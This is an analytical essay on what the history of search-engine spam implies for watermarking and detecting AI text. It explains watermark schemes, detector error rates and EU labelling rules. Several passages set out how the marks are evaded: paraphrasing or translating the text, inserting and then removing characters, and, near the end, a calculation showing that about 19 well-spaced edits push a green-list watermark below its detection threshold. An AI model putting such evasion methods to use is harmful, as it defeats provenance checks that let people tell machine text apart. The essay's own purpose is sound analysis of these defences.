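# What the history of search engine spam implies for watermarking and detecting AI text

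## Web spam, AI text provenance and what it means for a defence to last

Web spam means pages or links made to rank higher in search results than their usefulness warrants. Search engines have tried to filter it out automatically since the late 1990s. Text provenance means evidence of where a text came from, in particular whether an AI model produced or processed it. Research on marking and detecting AI text is much newer. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, dates most of it from 2023 onwards.

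In both web spam detection and AI text detection, some of the people whose text is checked gain when the detector makes a mistake, and they will try to cause one. Search engines have dealt with such people for more than twenty-five years. The question is what that experience implies about whether watermarks and AI text detectors can keep working when people try to beat them.

### How a page gets its rank, and what the rank is worth

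Google's guide to its search engine describes three stages. Programs called crawlers follow links and download the pages they find. An index stores what is on those pages. When somebody types a query, the engine looks up the matching pages and puts them in order, and spammers want to influence that order.

*Web Spam Taxonomy*, by the Stanford computer scientists Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, describes search ranking as a combination of two scores. Relevance measures how well the words on a page match the query. Importance measures how popular the page is on the web, regardless of the query.

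The textbook measure of relevance scores a page for each word in the query and adds up the scores. Each score is the word's share of the page multiplied by its rarity across all documents. If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, its share is 0.2, and if 4 out of 40 documents contain it, its rarity is 10, so the page scores 2 for "apple". A spammer can do little about how rare a word is on the web, but he can repeat it on a page as often as he likes.

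For importance, Google's founders devised PageRank, which Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, published in 1998. It treats a link as a kind of citation. If pages T1 to Tn link to page A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T, then

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn))

where d is a constant, usually 0.85. A link from a page with a PageRank of 4 and ten outgoing links therefore adds 0.85 × 0.4, or 0.34, to the page at the other end. Links from important pages count for more, and a page that links to everything passes on very little to each. A much-altered PageRank is still part of Google's core ranking systems, now alongside hundreds of other factors. Google does not sell places in these results, so a site that wants a better one has to deserve it or fake it.

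A higher place in search results is valuable because people click on what they see first. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), the press release for a €2.42 billion fine on Google, the ten results on the first page got about 95% of clicks on unpaid results on desktop computers, and the top result alone got about 35%. The first result on page two got about 1%. Some of that gap must come from better pages ranking higher, but position matters too, because moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half.

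Those figures are old, and the reward for ranking well has probably shrunk. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI-written summary, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. Longer queries and questions bring up summaries more often, so the summary may not account for the whole difference. By early 2026, 68% of American Google searches ended without a click, up from about 60% in 2024, according to SparkToro research reported in Search Engine Land's *Google zero-click searches hit 68% in early 2026*. Spammers seem to be targeting the AI-written answers too, since Google's current spam policies also cover attempts to manipulate them.

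### The main kinds of web spam

Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the practice of getting pages to rank higher. Much of it is harmless, such as writing clear headings and making a site easy to crawl. Black-hat SEO uses methods that the search engine forbids, most of which try to inflate one of the two scores or hide the attempt.

Spammers use keyword stuffing to make a page seem relevant to searches. They repeat the words that people search for, or add whole dictionaries of unrelated words, sometimes in white text on a white background so that visitors don't see them. To make a page seem important, a spammer builds a link farm, which is a large number of pages that all link to the one he wants to promote.

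Cloaking means showing the search engine a different page from the one users see. The web server recognises the crawler by its network address or the name it sends, and returns a legitimate-looking page. Google's example is a page about travel destinations for the search engine and a page about discount drugs for users. Doorway pages rank for many narrow, similar queries (one page for every town, say) and exist only to send visitors elsewhere.

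Spammers also break into other people's websites to get free hosting and a reputable domain for their pages. *deSEO*, by John, Yu and colleagues, analyses one such campaign from 2010. Over about ten weeks, the attackers placed nearly 37 million pages on more than 5,000 hacked servers to steer people towards fake antivirus software. To make each page look relevant to a search engine, a script looked up a popular search phrase on Google and combined snippets from the results with pictures from Bing. It then added 45 links to other such pages, five of them on other hacked sites.

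That script is also an early case of what Google now calls scaled content abuse, which means making many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, with little or no use to readers. Google's rule against it, introduced in March 2024, applies whether software, people or both wrote the pages (Google, 2024). A search engine can therefore act against a page full of AI text without detecting that AI wrote it.

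### Search defences from the late 1990s to 2026

Brin and Page wrote in 1998 that metadata, the descriptions site owners attach to their own pages, had largely failed in web search because people abused it. Google relied on links instead. Spammers then began to exploit links too, and by 2004 researchers had proposed TrustRank, which relies on reputable pages seldom linking to spam. Google announced Panda, aimed at poor and unoriginal content, in 2011 and made it part of its core ranking systems in 2015. Penguin, aimed at link spam, followed in 2012 and joined the core systems in 2016. Hummingbird, a general overhaul of ranking, came in 2013. The "helpful content" system, meant to favour pages written for people over pages written for search traffic, arrived in 2022 and joined the core systems in March 2024, the same month as the new rule on mass-produced pages. Google also runs dedicated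 spam detectors, including SpamBrain, and announces the larger revisions as "spam updates". Its public log lists one of these in 2025 and four in 2026, in March, June, August and September.

### Three ways to establish that a text came from AI

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that anyone with the secret key can test for. Anthropic said in August that future Claude models would carry one, using a version of a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024 (*How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). OpenAI announced text watermarks for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU on 5 October, according to the website Timewell (2026). Finding the watermark means that the model probably contributed to the text at some point. The test cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, and the absence of a watermark does not show that a person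 wrote the text, because another company's model would have used a different key or none.

A post-hoc detector, such as the well-known commercial program Pangram, tries to identify AI text without a planted mark. It looks for patterns of phrasing that are more common in AI prose than in human prose. The detector is convenient because it needs nothing from the company that made the model, but it has only those patterns to go on. *SoK*, a survey of watermarking research by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), points out that detectors trained on older models do less well on the output of newer ones.

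Signed metadata is a note attached to a file, recording that an AI system made or processed it. A cryptographic signature shows who issued the note and whether anybody has tampered with it. The usual standard is C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing software also use. This works tolerably well for pictures but mostly fails for prose, because the note is attached to the file rather than the words. Copying three paragraphs from a document into a web form leaves the note behind, and plain text has nowhere to store one. Puccetti rates signed metadata as fully reliable while it is present, but usable only in richer formats and easy to remove. The old web metadata failed because people lied in it, and although a signature deals with lying, it can't stop anybody from leaving the note out.

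The company could also keep a copy of everything its model writes and check doubtful text against those copies. Zhao and colleagues point out that this would take a great deal of storage, create records of private conversations, and could not cover models that people download and run themselves.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Claims about detectors usually give a single percentage, often without making clear what it is a percentage of. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 texts (the counts here are invented).

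| | Texts | Flagged as AI | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text, left as the model wrote it | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| AI text, reworked to escape detection | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Human text | 9,000 | 90 | 8,910 |

The detection rate is the share of AI text that the detector catches, here 840 out of 1,000, or 84%. This figure means little without the false positive rate, since a program that flags everything catches all AI text. The false positive rate is the share of human text that the detector wrongly flags, here 90 out of 9,000, or 1%. In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide for the Brookings Institution, Srinivasan (2024) doubts that a 1% false positive rate is low enough for many practical uses, including education.

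The base rate is the share of all the texts examined that are AI text, in this case 10%. It doesn't depend on the detector, but it affects how far anyone should trust a flag, because the less AI text there is, the larger the share of flags that fall on human writers. Base rates can be hard to measure. For web spam, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina collected three hand-checked samples from 2002 and 2003. In two of them, 6.9% and 8.1% of pages were spam, and in the third, 18% of sites were. The samples came from different crawls, and the people who checked them may have defined spam differently. The two authors settled on 10 to 15% of the web's content as a safe estimate.

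The evasion rate is the share of AI text that the detector misses when the text's maker has tried to evade it. In the table that is 120 out of 200, or 60%. This rate can't be worked out from the other figures. A vendor who tested this detector only on unaltered AI text would truthfully report that it catches 95%, but a customer worried about evasion would learn nothing from that about the evasion rate. All four rates also apply to search, with spam in place of AI text and honest pages in place of human text.

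Evasion rates are also the hardest of the four to measure in real use, because a text that evades the detector looks just like one it was right to pass. To measure them, researchers have to write evasive texts themselves or judge by hand the texts that the detector passed.

### What "durable" means

A defence is durable here if it still catches a useful share of evaders, at a tolerable false positive rate, years after they learned of it. "Useful" and "tolerable" have no fixed values. A search engine that wrongly moves an honest page down a few places does less harm than a university that wrongly accuses a student, so an error rate that is acceptable for the search engine may be unacceptable for the university.

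Claude's and ChatGPT's watermarks are months old at most, and the published method behind Claude's dates only from 2024. Nobody can yet say from experience how these marks hold up against people who have had five or ten years to practise evading them. Web spam has that long a history, with paid evaders, automated detectors and outside researchers who took measurements along the way. The evaders' task is similar too. In *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important*, Google describes spam as the use of techniques that mimic its signals of quality without delivering the quality. Somebody who reworks AI text until a detector passes it also imitates the signs of human writing.

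Calling a defence durable claims less than calling it unbeatable, and nobody credible claims to have an unbeatable defence for text. Anthropic says that a rewrite which replaces every word will remove its watermark. Puccetti finds that the methods trade one weakness for another. A watermark that survives heavy editing also survives when a stranger adds something malicious to the text, which the AI company then appears to have written, while a watermark that nobody can forge tends to be easy to remove.

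A defence that falls well short of that can still be too expensive for most attackers to beat. Srinivasan thinks roughly this is realistic for watermarks. They would be hard enough to evade that most AI text remains identifiable, though determined people would still manage it. But an attack can become cheaper even if the defence gets no worse, as Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina recorded in search. Running one's own link farm to manipulate PageRank had been prohibitively expensive, but within a few years it was very common because registering domains and renting web space had become cheap.

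Some defences work only on people who do not try to evade them. Google allows paid links as long as the site labels them as sponsored, which an honest advertiser will do but a link seller has every reason not to. Signed metadata on a text document has much the same weakness. Such defences can still be useful. For instance, an AI company that wants to keep machine-written text out of its training data may find that most of that text comes from people who never thought of hiding it. But a high detection rate on untouched text is evidence only of this kind of success, because the rate would be the same even if every evader were getting through.

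## How AI text is marked and detected in 2026

When several words would do equally well, a language model uses a random number to choose among them. A company that controls the random numbers can later check the text for traces of them. The watermarks of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all work this way, though the mathematics differs.

### From a list of likely words to a watermark

*How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, by the machine-learning author Raschka, describes how a model produces each token. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, which may hold around 250,000 tokens, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate program, the sampler, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete.

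Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", and the model gives "overcast" a probability of 80% and "grey" 20%. An ordinary sampler picks between them with a random number generator, which starts from a number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence. A watermarking sampler computes its seed from a secret key and the last few words of the text (four words, in Raschka's account of Claude). The seed changes with every new word, so the choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can recompute them.

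To test for a watermark, the key holder goes through a text token by token, recomputes the random values at each position from the key and the preceding tokens, and checks whether the token in the text is one those values favoured. The test requires neither the prompt nor the model. One match means little, because a human writer will often choose a favoured word by chance. But if a text of several hundred tokens matches the key more often than chance would explain, it probably came from the sampler that used that key.

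Because all of this happens in the sampler, a company can watermark an existing model without retraining it. But anyone who runs an open model on their own computer also chooses the sampler, and can choose one without a watermark.

### The green-list test

The green list, which researchers published in 2023, is the easiest watermark to work out by hand. At each position, the key and the preceding tokens split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The sampler then raises the scores of the green tokens so they appear more often. A person writing without the key uses green tokens only as often as expected by chance.

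Let n be the number of tokens in a text, γ the share of the vocabulary on each green list, and G the number of green tokens that the tester counts. Human text should contain about γn green tokens, give or take a standard deviation of √(nγ(1−γ)). The test measures how many standard deviations the count lies above that expectation:

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1−γ))

In a 200-token text with half the vocabulary green at each step (γ = 0.5), chance would give 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the tester counts 130, z = 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Only one or two human texts in 100,000 would score that high. The tester would flag texts with z above 2.3 for a 1% false positive rate, or above 3.1 for 0.1%.

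For the same 65% share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the text's length, so a text must be four times as long to double the score. In a text of 40 tokens, that share means 26 green tokens and a z of 1.9. Human text scores that high about one time in 25, so a careful tester would not flag the text. In a text of 800 tokens, the same share gives a z of 8.5.

The calculation treats each token as an independent coin toss, but tokens in repeated phrases are not independent. A phrase that occurs ten times would produce the same lists and the same result each time. Testers therefore count each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once, as Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) explain in *TextSeal2*, Meta's paper on its own watermark.

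The green list's drawback is that it changes the model's probabilities. For example, a boost might multiply the odds of every green token by seven. If two words were equally likely and only one is green, the green one now appears about 88% of the time, which does no harm if both were good. But if the right word had a probability of 99% and is red, the probability of a wrong green word can rise from 1% to nearly 7%. A stronger boost makes the watermark easier to detect but also makes such mistakes more common.

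### Watermarks that keep the average probabilities

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a way round this problem in 2022. His method gives each candidate token v a pseudo-random value R between 0 and 1, computed from the key and the preceding tokens. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token, the sampler picks the token with the largest value of

R^(1/p)

If the model gives "overcast" a probability of 80% and "grey" 20%, the sampler raises the random value for "overcast" to the power 1.25 and the value for "grey" to the power 5, then picks the word with the higher result. With values of 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.9 for "grey", the results are 0.42 and 0.59, so the sampler picks "grey". If the value for "grey" is 0.8 instead, its result drops to 0.33 and the sampler picks "overcast". The less likely word needs a much higher value, because the sampler picks "grey" only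 when its value exceeds the fourth root of the value for "overcast". The average fourth root of a random number between 0 and 1 is 0.8, so the sampler picks "grey" 20% of the time, which matches the model's probability.

The test gives each token a score of −ln(1 − R), where R is the value that the key assigns to that token. In text written without the key, these scores average 1. Watermarked text scores higher because tokens with large values are more likely to be chosen. The "grey" that was chosen with a value of 0.9 scores 2.3.

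Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text achieves a similar result with a tournament. The sampler draws several candidate words from the model's own probabilities, sometimes drawing the same word more than once, and pairs them off. In each round, the key gives every word a number, and the word with the higher number in each pair advances. Ties are broken at random. The last word left goes into the text. To test a text, the key holder adds up the numbers the key gives its words for every round and flags the text if the total is high enough.

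A tournament with two candidates and one round shows why the average probabilities stay the same. In our weather example, both candidates are "overcast" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are "grey" 4% of the time, so the key has no effect. In the other 32% of cases, the candidates differ and the key determines the winner. Since the key's numbers favour neither word in advance, "overcast" wins half of those cases, which brings its total to 64% + 16% = 80%, the same as before. Extra rounds give the key more influence over each choice without changing this average.

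Researchers call such methods "distortion-free", but only in the narrow sense that the probabilities stay the same when averaged over all possible keys. Li Xiang, the lead author of OpenAI's watermark, illustrated this with an example in a Chinese newspaper interview, 樊's *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026). In his example, a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of all keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The two words remain equally likely on average across all keys, but not under any single key.

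Under Aaronson's method, the key and the preceding tokens fully determine the next token, so a user who asks the same question twice gets the same answer. SynthID-Text keeps some randomness because it draws its candidate tokens at random. Code causes a related problem because it often repeats short sequences, and each repetition produces the same seed. Some samplers handle this by sampling without the watermark whenever a sequence recurs.

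The law firm ArentFox Schiff reports in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that the basic criticism of text watermarks is that they give up precision, because a model should choose whichever word fits best. The blogger Goedecke replies that this misunderstands the method, since a model that prefers "overcast" to "grey" by 80% to 20% will write "grey" a fifth of the time with or without a watermark. He is right about the average, though the criticism partly holds for the green list, which none of the three companies uses.

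Tests so far have not found that watermarking makes AI text noticeably worse. Google DeepMind gave watermarked answers to some of Gemini's users and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Anthropic. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. OpenAI tested its own watermark on its Astra model with several standard benchmarks and found no loss of practical importance. User ratings could miss small effects on particular kinds of writing, but there is no good theoretical reason to expect a large effect.

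### Why short, factual and exact text holds little signal

A watermark can work only where the model has a choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, after which the next word has to be "Mathematica". In the two-candidate tournament, a word with a probability of 99% fills both places 98% of the time, so the key can affect the choice in only 2% of cases, compared with 32% in the weather example.

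Under Aaronson's scoring rule, the chosen word scores 2.08 on average when four words are equally likely and 1.5 when two are. When only one word is possible, the average is exactly 1, the same as for human text.

If every token in a 200-token passage is an even choice between two words, the passage's total score will be about 100 above what human text would get. The standard deviation for human text is √200, or about 14, so the passage stands out by seven standard deviations. If only 20 of the tokens involve such a choice and the context forces the rest, the excess is 10, which is less than one standard deviation and no use as evidence. With the same proportion of choices, the second passage would have to be a hundred times longer, at 20,000 tokens, to stand out as clearly as the first.

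Real text lies between these cases, and a tester can improve on plain addition, for example by giving less weight to the forced tokens, which add noise but no signal. The tester doesn't know the model's probabilities, but can use another language model to estimate how open each choice was. Meta's first watermark, TextSeal, offers this weighting as an option.

Entropy measures how open the choice of the next token is. It is zero when only one token is possible and rises as more tokens become plausible. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) singles out coding as especially hard to watermark because its entropy is low. A wrong symbol breaks a program, although a model still has some freedom in comments and variable names. Proofreading is also hard to watermark, because if Claude corrects only the grammar of a human text, the watermark can be only in the corrections,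 and there may be too few of them to detect it.

Better algorithms have not solved the problem. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues tuned eight watermarking methods, compared them on seven tasks at three levels of entropy, and found that the methods struggled to perform consistently across the levels. Sander and colleagues also point out that no distortion-free watermark can obtain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes from that token. If the context leaves only one acceptable sentence, a person and a model will both write it, so no test of the words alone can tell which of them did.

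### OpenAI's textGrain and how much unedited text it catches

With its textGrain watermark, OpenAI decides what share of each choice's entropy the key may use, and leaves the rest to ordinary randomness. In Li's example, the key turns an even choice between two words, which has 1 bit of entropy, into a 70/30 choice, which has 0.88 bits. The key has used 12% of the entropy, and somebody who asks the same question again can still get a different answer.

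At each step, the sampler uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with random numbers, one row per block. It then works out how to favour the blocks with high numbers as strongly as possible while keeping the average probabilities as the model set them and keeping the key within its budget. This is known as an optimal transport problem. The sampler then picks a column of the table, draws a block according to the solution, and draws a token from that block. The detector adds up scores of the form −ln(1 − R), as in Aaronson's test.

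Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that some texts that would be detectable under Aaronson's method are undetectable under textGrain. They assume that, in a text of n tokens, a share n^(−p) still carries the watermark after editing, and the chance that the model picks a token other than its most likely one shrinks as n^(−q). For long texts, detection is possible under Aaronson's method when 2p + q is less than 1, while textGrain with a table of fixed size needs p + q to be less than 1/2.

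In an unedited text p is 0, and the two conditions become q < 1 and q < 1/2. Very roughly, in a text of 10,000 tokens, Aaronson's method can work even if the model departs from its most likely token only about once in 10,000 tokens, while textGrain requires about one departure in 100. This is because a key in Aaronson's method can turn a one-in-a-thousand word into a certainty, and a single such word is strong evidence. Under textGrain's formula, the key can multiply a word's probability by at most the number of columns in the table, so no single word can be such strong evidence. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also construct a toy watermark that keeps to an entropy budget without this weakness, which suggests that OpenAI or somebody else could do better.

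The trade journalist Rijo (2026) reports OpenAI's published detection rates for unedited text in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. OpenAI called the rates for mathematics "substantially lower" but gave no percentages in its text. It also said that textGrain did at least as well as the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures.

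If every psychology passage held the same amount of signal per token, a detector that caught 80% at 200 tokens should catch about 98% at 400. The actual figure of 95% would make sense if the model had much less freedom to choose words in some passages than in others. The same simple calculation suggests that the detector would miss more than half of 100-token passages, which are about as long as a short product review.

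Anthropic's explanations of Claude's watermark give no detection rates. Anthropic says only that confidence grows with length and that very short passages may not carry a reliable signal. The closest substitute for such figures is a test at Meta, where Sander and colleagues ran several watermarks on the same small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, as it answered general-interest questions. They set the methods to give equally varied answers, so that none could gain an advantage by making the text more repetitive. They used 200-token answers and a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of OpenAI's.

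| Method | Answers detected, ordinary sampling | Answers detected, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 (Meta's own) | 91% | 89% |

Speculative decoding is a common way to make models faster. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them together and replaces the first one it rejects. These replacements made up about a third of the text in Meta's experiments, and with most methods they either lose the watermark or carry it under a different key. OpenAI's own method for combining textGrain with speculative decoding brought detection back up to 84% but produced about 5% fewer tokens per drafting round.

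The table shows that ordinary engineering decisions, made to save time and money, can greatly weaken a watermark's signal before anybody has tried to remove it. Its figures are a poor guide to the detection rates for Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT, because Meta tested its own product against its own versions of the others, on a model far smaller than the ones those companies sell. On 2 December 2026 the French company Mistral described another watermark that also works with speculative decoding, in *Keyrings and TextOrca*, and reported detection rates of 91 to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

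### Detectors that need no watermark

Post-hoc detectors fall into two groups. Most commercial ones are trained classifiers. Their makers collect many texts written by people and many written by AI models, then train another model to tell them apart. Nobody has to specify the differences. Some are easy to see once somebody points them out, such as the fondness Anthropic mentions for the word "quietly" and for sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y". Others may be small shifts in the frequency of thousands of ordinary phrases.

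The cryptographers Fairoze, Garg and Jha argue that detectors can't count on AI text staying distinguishable from human writing. Companies design generative models to produce realistic text, so the differences should fade as the models improve, and detectors should make more mistakes.

That prediction is reasonable, but it had not come true by the summer of 2025. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and one open-source detector based on the language model RoBERTa. Their texts covered a range of topics, lengths and AI models. The commercial detectors beat the open-source one, and Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives, even on most passages of under 50 words. It was also the only detector that reliably caught AI text while keeping its false positive rate at or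 below 0.5%.

One explanation is that text can be realistic without being typical of human writing. Companies train their models to write answers that users like, which gives each model recognisable habits, and a model can write very well while keeping them. Goedecke similarly says that AI text has always carried a kind of watermark in its style. But a company could train these habits away, and a result from August 2025 is weak evidence about models released a year later.

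The second group of detectors, called "zero-shot", needs no training on examples of AI text. These detectors run the text through an existing language model and measure the surprise of each token, defined as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. AI text tends to have lower surprise than human text because language models mostly produce tokens that such models give a high probability.

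Raw surprise is a poor test by itself, because it depends on the subject. Ask a chatbot for a lighthouse keeper's sonnet about tax law, and the result will be full of unlikely words. A detector that never saw the prompt might take it for human work. Binoculars, a method that Hans and colleagues published in 2024, corrects for this by using two closely related language models and dividing one quantity by another:

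B = (average surprise of the actual tokens) / (average surprise to expect if the other model had written them)

To get the denominator, the method uses one model's probabilities for every possible next token to calculate how surprising that token would be, on average, to the other model. Where almost anything could follow in the sonnet, this expected surprise is high too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sonnet has an average surprise of 3.0 and an expected surprise of 3.6, so B is 3.0 / 3.6, or 0.83. A human essay might have the same average surprise but an expected surprise of only 2.8, which makes B 1.07. The method flags texts whose B falls below a threshold.

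An advantage of watermarks is that the false positive rate of the test can be calculated, because human text has no connection with the secret key. This holds if the software works properly and the text isn't too repetitive. For a classifier or Binoculars, the rate must be measured on samples of human writing, and it may be higher for writers who differ from those in the samples. But these post-hoc detectors can check text from any model.

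### Why companies began to mark text

OpenAI had a working text watermark years before it offered one to the public. In August 2024, after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, the company confirmed this and explained its hesitation. According to The Decoder (2024), the watermark survived light paraphrasing, but people could evade it by translating the text, having another model rewrite it, or inserting special characters and then removing them. OpenAI called this kind of evasion "trivial". It also worried that a watermark would count unfairly against non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English.

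There was also a commercial reason not to watermark. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, highlighted an April 2023 survey of ChatGPT users from the *Journal*'s report, in which nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. In a separate survey that month, people around the world favoured an AI detection tool by four to one. Willison concluded that a watermark would put a company at a disadvantage without stopping determined cheats, who could use another model. While marking was voluntary, this argument seems to have been sound.

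Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The law exempts systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user put in. The requirement took effect at the start of August 2026 (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*).

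Systems that were already on the market on 2 August got extra time, which seems to have just ended. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, a short news item of 2 December 2026, says that providers must mark AI output as of that day. The item most likely refers to the older systems, because new ones have had to comply since August, but it is a weak source for a legal deadline.

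A Code of Practice explains in more detail how companies can meet the duty. Signing it is voluntary, and Anthropic says there are around 190 signatories, including several major AI providers. The Code has a length threshold for text, which is sensible because a couple of sentences can hold little signal. It also commits companies to making detection possible, since a mark that only the company can check would be little use to a regulator or a newspaper. So far the companies have met this commitment by giving selected organisations access to their detectors.

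By December 2026 three of the largest providers had watermarks in use or on the way.

| Company | Method | Which text | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini | 2024 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Claude, worldwide | Models launched from 2 August 2026, with older ones added later |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; API text in any country if the customer turns it on | Announced 5 October 2026 |

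Google began marking AI text before the law required it. According to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, it has marked Gemini's text since 2024. Anthropic marked its new models first and then added older ones. By early December, the list in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* had grown to 19 models, going back as far as Claude Opus 3. The watermark also applies when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

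Six of the older Claude models come with a warning that their text may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how often unlikely words appear. Developers often change these settings for reasons unrelated to watermarking, so some Claude text will lack a detectable mark even though nobody meant to avoid one.

Anthropic says it marks text everywhere because it has no durable way to restrict the watermark to one region. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex will mark text by default only for eligible users in the EU, in a rollout that OpenAI expected to take some weeks from early October. For business customers who build on OpenAI's models through its API (the interface for other companies' software), the watermark is off by default, but they can switch it on anywhere.

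OpenAI says it is starting in one region to leave room to learn from real use. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The choice also fits the old worry about losing users to rivals. Every major competitor in the EU has the same duty, but in the United States a company that marks its text competes with companies that don't. A student in Ohio who uses ChatGPT will therefore get unmarked text by default, while a student in Lyon who enters the same prompt should get watermarked text.

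## Where the comparison between web spam and AI text holds and where it fails

The case for learning about AI text from web spam is an argument by analogy with three premises:

1. In both, some people gain when the detector makes a mistake, and they adapt to it.
2. In both, the detector judges by traits that these people can change without losing what they want.
3. In both, the defender can adapt as well.

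If all three premises are true, the history of search should be a reasonable guide to how watermarks and detectors will fare. Each is at least partly true, but each also faces an objection, and the list leaves out some important differences between web spam and AI text.

### Many users of AI text have nothing to hide

Spam is bad by definition because spammers make pages mainly to manipulate rankings, but text can be AI-generated without having any such purpose. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* points out that some of the best uses of generative AI will carry the same watermark as a list of generic productivity tips written entirely by Claude.

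Honest users can also weaken a watermark by accident. Adobe gives the example of someone who asks a second model to rewrite a text in the house style, which replaces many of the first model's word choices. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) call for marks that withstand ordinary alterations as well as deliberate attacks.

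Most people who use AI text have no motive to evade detection, but the comparison with web spam only requires that enough of them do. Most website owners were honest too, and spam still forced search engines to change how they ranked pages. Users without that motive do make a negative result harder to interpret, because a text without a detectable watermark may come from someone evading detection, from someone who removed the watermark through ordinary editing, or from a person who wrote every word. We can therefore learn something about deliberate evaders from the history of web spam, but little about the total share of AI text that a detector will miss.

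### Watermarks sit in the words that matter least

A spammer wants visitors, and white text on a white background can raise a page's relevance score without putting any of them off. Someone passing off AI text wants a grade, a sale or a published article, and "grey" serves that purpose as well as "overcast". The idea that people can manipulate a signal without harming their own goal fits watermarks even better than it fits spam. A watermark relies on choices where either word would do, so an evader can change those same words without damaging the text.

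AI text paraphrased by another model is as artificial as it was before. Goedecke (2026) points out in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that even a relatively weak model without a watermark can do the paraphrasing. Anthropic says that once somebody has replaced every word, it is arguable whether the text still counts as AI-generated, which is fair if a person did the rewriting.

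If spammers can get a high ranking only by making a useful page, the search engine has achieved its purpose, which is to help people find useful pages. AI text that perfectly imitates human writing still defeats a detector, because the detector's purpose is to identify text as AI-generated, however good it is.

### Search engines can judge an old page again

Google can apply a new rule to pages that have been online for years. Pedro Dias, who spent nearly six years on Google's search quality and webspam teams, warns publishers of bulk AI text about this in Search Engine Journal's *The House Doesn't Publish Its Tells*. He calls any visibility they gain rented, because they can lose it the day a filter changes.

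The sampler, by contrast, fixes a watermark when it generates the text. If Anthropic adopts a stronger method in 2028, everything Claude wrote in 2026 will still carry the old pattern. The company can improve its test for old text, but it can't add more signal to that text.

Post-hoc detectors are closer to search engines in this respect, because anybody who has kept an old text can run it through a new detector. Retesting helps less when it is too late to act on the result. A spammer keeps the money he made before the search engine dropped his pages, and a student may have graduated by the time a better detector comes out. So the third premise holds for post-hoc detectors and for text that models have yet to write, but mostly fails for watermarked text already in circulation.

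### Forging a sign and removing one

A new web page starts with no links and few visitors, so a spammer can't get it to rank without forging signs of quality, which takes effort. If each link adds 0.34 to a page's PageRank, a spammer who wants to add 34 needs a hundred links, and the linking pages need PageRank of their own.

Unlike a web spammer, someone hiding AI use wants the default result, "no watermark found", which is what any text without a watermark gets. He only has to remove the watermark or use a model that doesn't add one.

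A few edits can be enough to defeat the green-list test. Suppose a 200-token text has 130 green tokens, 30 more than expected by chance. At a false positive rate of 1%, the tester flags a text with 117 or more. The evader can lower the count without knowing which tokens are green. If the green list at each position depends on the four tokens before it, changing one token also reshuffles the lists for the next four, so each change returns five positions to chance. The text started with an average of 0.15 extra green tokens per position, so each change removes 0.75 on average. About 19 well-spaced changes, or fewer than one token in ten, bring the expected count down to 116, just below the threshold.

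The watermark is harder to evade in a longer text. In an 800-token text with the same share of green tokens, the evader would need nearly 120 changes, or about one token in seven. The watermarks in commercial use differ from this one. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's completely, which may well be true, but an evader only needs to bring the score below the threshold.

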